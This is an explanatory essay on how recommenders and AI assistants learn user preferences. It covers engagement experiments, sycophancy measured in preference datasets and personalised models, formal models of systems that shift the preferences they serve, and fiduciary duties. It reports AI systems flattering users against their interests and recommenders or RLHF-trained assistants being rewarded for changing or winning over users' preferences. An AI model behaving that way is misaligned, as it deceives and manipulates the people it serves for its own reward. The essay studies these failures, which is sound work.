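The experiment was also limited to people willing to leave for $25 a week, and it took place during an unusually tense period. The effect might be quite different if everybody left at once, because much of the downside of leaving is that one's friends are still there. But it is the largest experiment of its kind, about 20 times the size of the largest before it. It also showed that the usual correlational methods are unreliable. Applied to the same data, they gave results that differed from the experimental ones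 in unpredictable directions. So if a company finds that its heaviest users are its happiest, this is almost no evidence about whether its product makes them happy.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Language-model assistants usually learn from ratings instead of watch time. A rating is at least a judgement about the answer, but people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, if a user asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother over a misunderstanding, a sycophantic assistant might praise her for setting boundaries.

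*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) warns that sycophantic behaviour can reinforce false or harmful beliefs. It cites OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of a version of GPT-4o because of sycophancy, after which the company published a post-mortem. It also cites a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, which reports that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to act considerately towards others and makes them more dependent on it. If sycophancy does promote dependence, users will return to a sycophantic assistant more often, and its developer can't treat those visits as a sign that it is helping them.

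A measure of sycophancy has to distinguish mistaken agreement from agreement with a correct claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model classify both the user's claim and the answer, and counted an answer as inappropriate agreement when it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The classifier matched the verdict of human judges on about 92% of test items.

They first checked whether the human choices that developers use for training favour agreement. In three public datasets, they compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were.

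| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors comparing models) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

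The gaps, in percentage points, are fairly small overall, and much of the preference for agreement appears when the user is right. This weakens the popular explanation that assistants flatter people because people like flattery. But when a Chatbot Arena visitor made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, such as the one about the brother, the more agreeable answer won much more often than it lost. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, so the preference seems to depend on who is rating and what they think their task is.

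Even when the agreement in preferred answers is justified, a reward model trained on them can learn to favour agreement when the user is wrong. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. A reward model that based its scores only on agreeableness would learn to add a bonus of $\ln(35.5/24.9)$, or about 0.35, for the more agreeable of two answers. It would add the same bonus when the user was wrong, and its scores would still be perfectly coherent. Real reward models use much more information than this, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train one on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy the data produce.

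Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters, and the instructions given to a judge can have a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers picked 20 worthy-sounding values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a marking scheme for each. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when trained on schemes that emphasised a value, and 36.9% when trained on schemes that favoured its opposite. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant instruction can produce sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

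### What a user profile does to an answer

A personalised assistant often reads a short profile of the user before it reads her question. If knowing the user helps the assistant benefit her, the profile should not make it worse at telling her when she is wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models, using 3,298 messages they had generated to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person. Each model answered the same messages under several conditions. In one, it saw only the message. In others, it first saw a one-paragraph profile of the message's supposed author, a profile of somebody else, or a long conversation.

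| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with her | +3.53 |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long technical conversation only | −1.45 |

Inappropriate agreement increased when the profile fitted the user, as personalisation systems intend, but somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Companies have since released successors to most of these models. The rate also depended on how the user wrote. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when she seemed open to it.

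The messages were written to provoke this failure with these particular characters, so the test can't show how often real users get flattered. It also measures what the assistant writes, not how it affects the reader. But the test does separate two effects that a satisfaction score would combine. A profile might improve an assistant's tone, examples and guesses about what the user already knows, while making it less likely to correct her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems could summarise the profile differently or leave it out when a question calls for a factual correction. A developer could test that by having accountants mark tax answers written with and without the profile.

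### Where personalisation helped

There is some good evidence that personalisation benefits users, though less than one might expect from the size of the industry. Participants in the Twitter study wanted the tweets in their engagement-based feed slightly more than those in the chronological one, and felt slightly happier reading them. In Schleef's experiment, personalised algorithms that served only the user led people to better choices, which also supports the idea that personalisation can help when it has the right goal.

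In another part of the Twitter study, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed is as personal as Twitter's own, but it is based on what people say they want instead of what they engage with. It made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-based feed did. The ranking used only their answers about which tweets they wanted, so their emotions are a separate measure of whether the feed did them good.

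The two answers aren't entirely separate, because the same person gave both about the same tweet, one after the other. If a tweet has just annoyed someone, she will naturally say she doesn't want more like it. A stronger test would use a user's answers from one week to learn her preferences, then measure her mood the next week. The researchers also had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement.

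The new feed also contained less political hostility than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. This may please the reader but harm everyone else, and a measure of her welfare wouldn't necessarily detect that harm. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those less hostile to the other side, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

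A video service could run a similar comparison over a longer period. It could randomly assign each user a ranking trained on what they watch, a ranking trained on whether they were glad the next morning about what they had watched, or a list of popular titles that is the same for everyone. Comparing the groups' mood a month later would show whether either kind of personalisation was better for users than none. If the effects were as small as those from leaving Facebook, each group would need several thousand users, which a large service has. The service would also have to keep the mood survey out of the training data, because a score the system has learned to raise is no longer an independent check on it.

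## When the system changes the preferences it learns

A recommender's predictions usually improve because it has learned more about the user, but they can also improve because the user has become easier to predict. Suppose a new subscriber to the video service ranks documentaries above short clips and, when offered both, picks the documentary 70% of the time, whatever the hour. If the service always predicts a documentary, it is right 70% of the time. Clips earn the service more money, so for six weeks it fills the top of her screen with them, and most evenings she watches what is there. When the service next offers her both side by side, she picks the clips 95% of the time.

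The best prediction about her is now right 95% of the time. The swaps index, which measures how far her choices depart from a single ranking, has fallen from 0.30 to 0.05. Her original ranking and her final one are both perfectly coherent, but they disagree about her welfare. Every evening of clips in place of a documentary left her worse off by the original ranking and better off by the final one. The final ranking fits her recent choices more closely, but only because the service spent six weeks producing it. Khosrowi and Beck had such self-fulfilling predictions in mind when they doubted that recommenders have real information about welfare.

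Economists usually take preferences as given, which makes it hard to count a change in preferences as a harm. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that manipulating preferences differs from an ordinary externality like pollution because it alters what economists use to evaluate welfare. If a factory made its neighbours like smoke, economists using the standard method would find no damage left to compensate.

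Choices can also change without any change in preferences. The subscriber may have watched clips because they were at the top of the screen, which is why the service needs the side-by-side test. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people express preferences while keeping the underlying goal fixed. Participants compared short stretches of driving in a game where the driver lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. A learning algorithm relies on an assumption about how people make such comparisons, for example that they add up the points in each stretch or judge how far the driver departed from the best possible play.

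Showing people the relevant numbers, or training them to judge the way the algorithm assumed, made their answers fit the assumption closely. Training didn't always carry over to a new task, and rewording the question worked only in some settings. Fixed scoring rules defined the true goal, so a closer fit helped the algorithm learn it. For a real user's tastes, there are no such rules to check against. A developer who trains users to give ratings that fit the algorithm's assumption better can't tell from the ratings alone whether the training changed their answers or their tastes.

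### A model in which preferences can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. In the usual model of an AI system's decisions, the system's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function evaluates each step. They add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that too:

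$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The first expression gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current states and the system's action. The second is the value of a step as judged by someone in cognitive state $\theta$. A person can judge the same step differently in different cognitive states, so "the best policy" may have no clear meaning. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

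In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one is worth +100. If we assume that doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, three steps come out like this:

| Preferences used to judge each step | Show conspiracy theories three times | Do nothing three times |
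|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | −300 | 0 |
| Those he has at the time | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Those he ends with | +300 | 0 |

Existing systems resemble different rows of this table. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which optimises rewards over many steps, add up clicks as they happen, so they come close to using current preferences. In RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it. This resembles using final preferences, and it can reward an assistant for winning the reader over, for example by flattery.

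Using Bob's initial preferences looks safest in this case because it protects him, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one. If he changed his mind, it would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of a patient who endorsed his unhealthy patterns of thought at the time. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them without it.

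A user's initial preferences can even give a system a reason to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. If the assistant serves his initial preferences, it will push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

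Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in total. The other five are more cautious or more selective:

| Standard | Rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Judge by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Serve current preferences, but leave their natural development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
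| Myopic | Look only one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays immediately, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Judge everything by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every version of the person rates the policy at least as highly as inaction, and take no policy that another permitted one improves on | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

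A natural response is to shorten the system's planning horizon, so that it has too little time to gain from changing anyone's preferences. Suppose a service gets 3 units of engagement an evening from the subscriber's present tastes and could get 5 if she preferred clips, but would lose 40 units while changing her tastes. It would take 20 evenings to make up the loss, so a system that plans a hundred evenings ahead would change her tastes, while one that plans ten ahead wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system that maximises current preferences will make the change, given a long enough horizon.

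Short horizons have the opposite weakness. Clickbait raises engagement today but reduces the user's trust later, so a system is rewarded for avoiding it only if it optimises over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

They conclude that every standard they considered either permits unwanted influence or forbids too much. Their tiny, invented examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system has complete information about the person's possible reward functions and how its actions affect them. Real systems lack this information, but the assumption means that missing information can't explain the difficulty in the examples.

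Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes. Other policies can pass too, though. The standard becomes restrictive when versions of the person disagree. It would allow a service to fix its subtitles, which the subscriber wants both before and after her six weeks of clips, but it gives no guidance on the clips.

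### How far systems move people

The incentive to change users is easy to demonstrate in simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted according to an existing economic model. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the whole group's preferences to one spot. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

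They scored each recommender by how much a user would have valued the items she chose if her preferences had developed in a way they considered safe, such as under random recommendations. If the subscriber now values an evening of clips at 6 but would have valued it at 3 without the promotion, the gap of 3 counts against the service. On this measure, the reinforcement-learning system did 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than a system penalised for such shifts. A model trained only on past interactions could predict the shifts almost as well as one given the true dynamics, so a company might be able to forecast them before releasing a new algorithm. But they built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, and in 2022 nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

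Language models that play users add little evidence here. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 of them scroll through a catalogue that recommended only action and horror films, then rate 500 random films. They tended to rate those two genres higher, mainly after scrolling through more than 20 pages. Language models are trained on many accounts of people coming to like what they see often, so they may be imitating that effect even if human viewers wouldn't behave the same way.

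Real people respond to recommendations in the laboratory. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants used three music recommenders of different accuracy and rated each song from 1 to 9 after hearing it. A cue predicting whether they would like the song changed their ratings, depending on how much they trusted the system. But a rating given just after a cue may not last until the next day, let alone amount to a change of taste.

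The best evidence on change over weeks comes from conversations with a chat model in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

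In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, that advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. People's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Their feeling that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and also fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

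So people came to want the model more while enjoying it less. A developer who trained on first-day ratings would overestimate how much users would like the model a month later. One who trained on what users wanted at the end would count their growing attachment as a success. Neither signal would show that four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

Several of the study's null results matter as much as its effects. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3). Giving the model access to a user's earlier conversations, which most people would call personalisation, had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful users found it. The researchers also set each version's warmth in advance, so no system in the study learned to make people attached. The experiment shows that a model's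 manner can change what people want, but not that commercial systems learn to exploit this.

### Welcome changes

No test based only on a person's rankings before and after a change can separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson but later wouldn't want to miss one. Every number in the table stays the same, but few people would now want the system to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples: changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

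Some apparent changes in preference are discoveries. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) observes that people often need experience to find out what they value. If the subscriber had never seen a good clip, her first ranking was partly a guess, and the later one rests on better information. But what people can learn from experience depends on how the platform arranges it. Someone who only ever eats blue cheese with honey can't tell which of the two she likes. The paper treats consumption as data and argues that discovery depends on which goods people have encountered together. Recommendations can introduce people to products they had overlooked, or reinforce a pattern of exposure that keeps them from learning what they like.

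Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes people who learned something about themselves from recommendations. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown thinks such experiences can make people more authentic. He discusses two parts of authenticity: acting on desires they endorse on reflection, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and understanding themselves well enough to know which desires those are. In his view, the recommendations prompted House to ask a question about who she was, and she answered it herself rather than letting the algorithm decide.

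Brown contrasts this with an invented case. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. When her feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she must still behave like one, and she reduces contact with her relatives to change that. But the system may have picked the content because of where she lives. If so, she has distanced herself from her family to get rid of a trait she doesn't have.

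### Tests for a legitimate change

One popular test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. House does. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test in a proposal that judges whole trajectories of preferences instead of single choices. If $\tau$ is everything that happened up to time $T$ and $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the end, the system may use only policies for which

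$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. The obvious objection is that Bob, as a convinced conspiracy theorist, looks back with great satisfaction. A system that changes someone thoroughly enough will always pass.

It would also help to ask the user beforehand whether she wants the change. Someone who enrols in an opera course may prefer pop music now but want to come to love opera. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent this directly, because its reward functions evaluate steps and not the change from one reward function to another, which they list as a limitation. But requiring prior consent would exclude too much. House could hardly have asked to discover something she didn't suspect, and a child can't judge in advance what it would be like to love reading.

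A second approach is to examine the process that produced the preference. Brown discusses an account of manipulation by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define it as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards somebody else's ends. By this definition, a service manipulates a teenager if it learns when she feels worthless and sells to her then. The definition does not easily cover Farah, who was misled even though nobody targeted her weaknesses or intended her to draw any conclusion.

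Kanwal and Tran would also require that the system not increase factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would count against Farah's feed if it lets her believe something false about why it shows her particular posts. But if applied strictly at every step, the requirement might also forbid a physics teacher from starting with a simplified theory that students later have to unlearn.

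They also try to limit the process numerically. They compare the person's preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

They then cap both the total of these distances and the distance at any one time. Because this formula compares averages, it can miss some influence. If a system is equally likely to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right, her average position doesn't move, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence, would detect this.

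A deeper objection is that the size of a change has little to do with whether it is good. Telling someone she is allergic to nuts rightly changes her food preferences at once. The baseline is also hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be a human tutor for an educational system, and they accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. Preferences adapted to deprivation raise the same problem, since leaving them alone preserves its effects.

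Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, puts more weight on what the person can still do. On this view, satisfying a preference that a system has induced isn't equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment she endorses and can revise. Relevant questions include whether she has meaningful options, understands the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change her goals. Some evidence suggests that people use such powers when they have them. In a 2022 experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, which Brown cites, participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to do so, and kept them into the final weeks.

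But an exit is useful only to someone who might want to leave. Bob can close the app whenever he likes, but if it influences him successfully, he will no longer want to. Ruan recognises that a platform may make leaving psychologically difficult, which is harder to detect than a missing cancel button. A change can also be good without being reversible. Someone who has learned to read can't go back to seeing letters as meaningless shapes, and we don't think her teacher wronged her.

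These tests fail in different cases, so it makes sense to use several, but some help more than others with the subscriber. She endorses the clips now and can leave, so the case against the service rests on how it produced her preference. It promoted the clips because they earned more, and would have done the same if they were bad for her. This matters a great deal on the evidential view, because a preference is evidence that something is good for a person only if she would have been less likely to form it had the thing been bad for her.

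Suppose there is a 50% chance that clips are better for a user than documentaries. Suppose also that, if she sampled both freely, she would come to prefer clips 90% of the time when they are better for her and 30% of the time when they are worse. Her preference for clips would then raise the probability that they are better to 75%. But if six weeks of promotion would make her prefer clips 90% of the time in either case, the probability stays at 50%, however consistently she then chooses them.

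A service could investigate which case applies by promoting different series to randomly chosen users and measuring how often each group comes to prefer the series promoted to it. Suppose people who watch without any promotion are glad they watched some of the series and regret watching others, but promotion makes users prefer all of them about equally. The preferences that result from promotion are then poor evidence of benefit. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences can't use this argument as it stands, and still has to say whether the subscriber's earlier or later preferences count.

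Explaining recommendations would help users apply some of these tests themselves. Farah could have dismissed her feed if she had been told that its content reflected her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain which similarities they rely on, though he acknowledges that the most sophisticated systems are still hard to explain. He also sees a risk in control, because a music service that played only what House asked for would never have offered her the playlist that made her think. He suggests telling the user that she often engages with content popular with a certain group and asking whether she wants more, so that she can decline, accept, or wonder why the pattern exists.

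## Who may decide what benefits the user

Suppose a budgeting assistant moves money between its users' current and savings accounts, and learns from past transfers what each user prefers. Two users, Dana and Eli, follow the same rule. Each spends $500 a week, wants to end the week with $200 in the current account, and puts anything above that into savings. Dana earns $550 every week, so she saves $50 each time. Eli earns $800 one week and $300 the next, so he puts $300 into savings in a good week and takes $200 out in a bad one. Over any two consecutive weeks, each saves $100.

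In the transfer log, Dana looks perfectly consistent, while Eli looks like someone who keeps undoing his own decisions.

### Two errors and who bears them

If a company treats a user's coherent preferences as her welfare, it can mistake harm for benefit. Suppose a user named Dana steadily prefers to save, but she owes money on a credit card that charges 22% interest while her savings earn 4%. Each $100 she saves instead of paying off the card costs her about $18 a year. An assistant that has learned her preference will keep moving money into her savings and count every transfer as a success.

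If the company treats incoherent preferences as a defect in the person, it can overrule someone who has made no mistake. It might conclude that Eli lacks self-control and lock his savings. He would then finish a bad week with nothing in his current account, and an extra $50 bill would put him into overdraft.

The first error mainly harms people who choose consistently because of habit, addiction or a lack of options, like the woman who applies only for cleaning jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences do not become more informed or rational by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. The company will still report that these users are well served.

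The second error mainly harms people whose circumstances keep changing, such as those who work irregular shifts, look after a sick parent, or share a phone with their children. Economists have linked consistency scores to income and wealth, so a policy of correcting inconsistent users might well correct poorer users more often. But those scores come from budget experiments, which don't show how large the difference would be in a commercial product. Eli only appears inconsistent because the log leaves out his pay.

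Better data would reduce both errors. But with the same data, a company that overrules users more readily will help some people like Dana but harm some like Eli.

### The case for deference

A company could avoid overruling anyone by always giving people what they prefer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines the reasons for doing so in an article that shares its title with Bernheim's earlier paper. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, sets out three premises that Bernheim finds in standard welfare economics:

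1. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern our judgements.
3. When we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves.

A coherence test provides evidence only for the second premise, and only if the developer runs it on the user's own choices instead of on fitted scores.

The best-known argument for the first premise comes from J. S. Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought that outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not apply to the person concerned. Friedrich Hayek similarly based his case for liberty on how little anyone knows of what other people know. For example, Eli knows which shifts he has next week, and the assistant doesn't. Bernheim adds that people know how they feel, while others can only make educated guesses.

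Other arguments for deference don't depend on who judges better. Bernheim also thinks a person's views about her life should come first because it is her life. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron worries that manipulating people's choices for their own good could harm their self-respect, even when the manipulators are right. Gârbacea argues that assistants should learn individual preferences partly so that users can define their own values instead of having dominant norms imposed on them. A company allowed to overrule users for their own good can also abuse that power for profit, and users will struggle to tell when it does.

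Sunstein replies that choosing well requires predicting how you will feel, as well as knowing how you feel now. Outsiders may predict this better when the choice requires technical knowledge, as with the employees who bought dominated insurance plans. Bernheim tries to accommodate such cases by distinguishing direct judgements, about what a person wants for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about which option will provide it. In his example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the wrong box and gets a pear. Telling her where the apple is respects what she wants. Sunstein calls this means paternalism and compares it to a GPS, which lets the driver pick the destination.

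But he doubts the distinction protects much, since few choices that concern regulators involve things people want purely for their own sake. Even Norma probably wants the apple for its taste or for her health. He settles on a presumption that regulators should respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are informed and reasonably free of bias. The presumption no longer holds if a choice does serious damage, such as an early death, and the person gets far too little in return.

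These arguments support letting people choose, but they give much less support to a system that predicts what people would pick and chooses for them. The company behind such a system is also an outsider. It selected the data and the model and decided which choices to treat as mistakes. Mill's worry about general presumptions applies to an assistant that infers Eli's character from thirty transfers. A company that took deference seriously would carry out his instructions and ask him about anything it didn't understand.

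### Choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and *Brave new world?* (2025), Sunstein has proposed a more active role for AI. A user answers a choice engine's questions about herself and what she wants, and it recommends one or more options. For example, she might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours.

The engine can also try to correct ignorance and bias. Sunstein is particularly interested in internalities, which are harms that people do to their future selves. Someone might refuse to pay $800 more for a fuel-efficient car that would save her $8,000 over ten years, because she gives too little weight to the future. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. But he also cites research in which people who received detailed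 information about fuel economy didn't choose different cars, which suggests they were already taking it into account. A designer therefore needs evidence of bias for each kind of purchase.

Engines can be more or less paternalistic. A mild one might only recommend a retirement plan. A moderate one might make an expensive plan harder to choose by showing an "are you sure?" prompt or requiring extra clicks. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it rates best. Sunstein favours a high degree of freedom of choice, though he thinks strong evidence of harm can override that presumption.

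The main attraction of an engine is that it can treat people differently. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Suppose a warning about takeaway food leads 100 users who overspend on it to cut back by $2 a week, and 100 users who don't overspend to cut back by $10. Most of the average reduction of $6 comes from people who had no problem. An engine could show the warning only to users who would benefit. It could also leave out people who dislike such messages. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

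A choice engine could help Eli without restricting him. In a good week, it could show him that he will probably need $200 back the following week, and offer him the choice of saving $100 instead of $300. If he accepts, he will finish the bad week with exactly $200 in his current account and won't have to withdraw anything.

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can improve people's lives while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that keeping every option open isn't enough. Mill also valued choice because people develop their judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. Someone who follows an engine's advice on every car, insurance policy and career move for ten years is still free to ignore it, but she may no longer be able to tell when she should. The worse her own judgement gets, the more reason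 she has to defer, and the more easily a dishonest engine can exploit her. The essay predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation will use engines as tools while others defer to them, which would widen existing inequalities.

The evidence for this is indirect. The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on exams taken without it. This shows that help can get in the way of learning. But those students were trying to learn, whereas most people choose a mortgage only a few times in their lives and have little skill to lose. A company could test the worry by giving randomly chosen users an engine for a year, taking it away, and comparing their later decisions with other users'. It could also ask users to state their priorities before they see a recommendation, so they still do some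 of the weighing themselves.

The essay's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an engine's designer has to decide what counts as a bias, because the engine recommends what the user would choose if she were informed and unbiased. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that Eli's behaviour alone can't show whether his withdrawals come from impatience, though they might look that way.

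Sunstein suggests that engines could let users say what they care about and how much information they want. He also suggests legal limits on dominated options and hidden fees. Those limits would stop customers paying more for the same thing, but they provide little guidance on whether someone should spend $2,000 on a holiday or put it into her pension.

### What an adviser owes a client

The law treats some people who make decisions for others, such as trustees and lawyers, as fiduciaries, who must act with loyalty and care towards those who depend on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it would be inefficient for everyone to acquire a doctor's or lawyer's expertise whenever they needed it. But relying on an expert leaves the client vulnerable, and no contract can specify everything the expert should do, so fiduciary duties cover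 the rest.

Conversational AI systems currently have no fiduciary duty to their users, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). An assistant could therefore favour an advertiser over its user without telling her. An assistant with a fiduciary duty would at least have to disclose the conflict of interest.

A person with a duty to serve someone else's interests must still work out what those interests are. Benthall and Shekman propose that designers establish what the system is for, whom it serves and what is in those people's best interests before working out how to make it loyal. One model is the prudent investor rule in trust law, which holds trustees to modern portfolio theory, a scientific standard of asset management, rather than to each beneficiary's tastes. When a beneficiary knows little about investing, that standard is a more reliable guide than their past choices.

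Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods already owe their users these duties morally. Power over someone isn't enough to make a relationship fiduciary, since employers have power over their staff. What matters is that the developer has built a product that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. Lange lists four duties:

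- *Loyalty*: the developer must not put its own interests ahead of the user's.
- *Care*: it must make competent decisions and find out whether its product is harming people.
- *Candour*: it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including about later changes.
- *Good faith*: it must use its control over the product only for purposes consistent with what users signed up for.

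A developer can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anybody. Suppose a trustee puts a client's money into a business in which she has a stake of her own. Even if the investment does well, she has breached her duty, because her client can't rely on her judgement. Similarly, if a bank pays the budgeting company for every savings account its users open, the company has a conflict of interest even if the accounts are good. Lange would have the company remove the conflict if it can, stop the conflict from influencing its decisions if it can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible.

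The company breaches its duty of care if it could check whether its transfers are leaving users with expensive debt but does not, even if a check would have found nothing. Lange recognises that checking requires the company to observe users more closely, which gives it more power over them.

Good faith is the duty that best protects people like Eli. Lange imagines a developer that makes an existing assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer announces the change and its reasons, and expects to lose engagement. Lange considers this a breach of good faith even if the developer is right, because users agreed to an assistant, not to the developer's idea of how they should live. The developer should consider making the new behaviour optional. Changes to comply with the law or prevent abuse are different, provided those are the real reasons.

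This protection starts only when the user signs up. Lange gives developers wide latitude over the initial design, so locking Eli's savings might breach good faith if the company added the lock after he signed up, but not if the lock was already there. The company would still have to tell him about the lock, but telling him may not help much if every budgeting app has one.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object more generally to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They worry that the companies' conflicts of interest are built into the business, that enforcement would be difficult at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to assistants that people come to rely on. He also asks for independent review and for changes inside the company, such as separating the teams responsible for engagement from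 those that design what users see. This makes the proposal more practical, but both teams still work for the same company. Lange warns that developers may adopt weak measures and claim to have complied.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its social role, much as we expect different things of an accountant and a personal trainer. The system would still have to learn a user's preferences, but it would treat them only as information about how to do its job for her, not as the goal.

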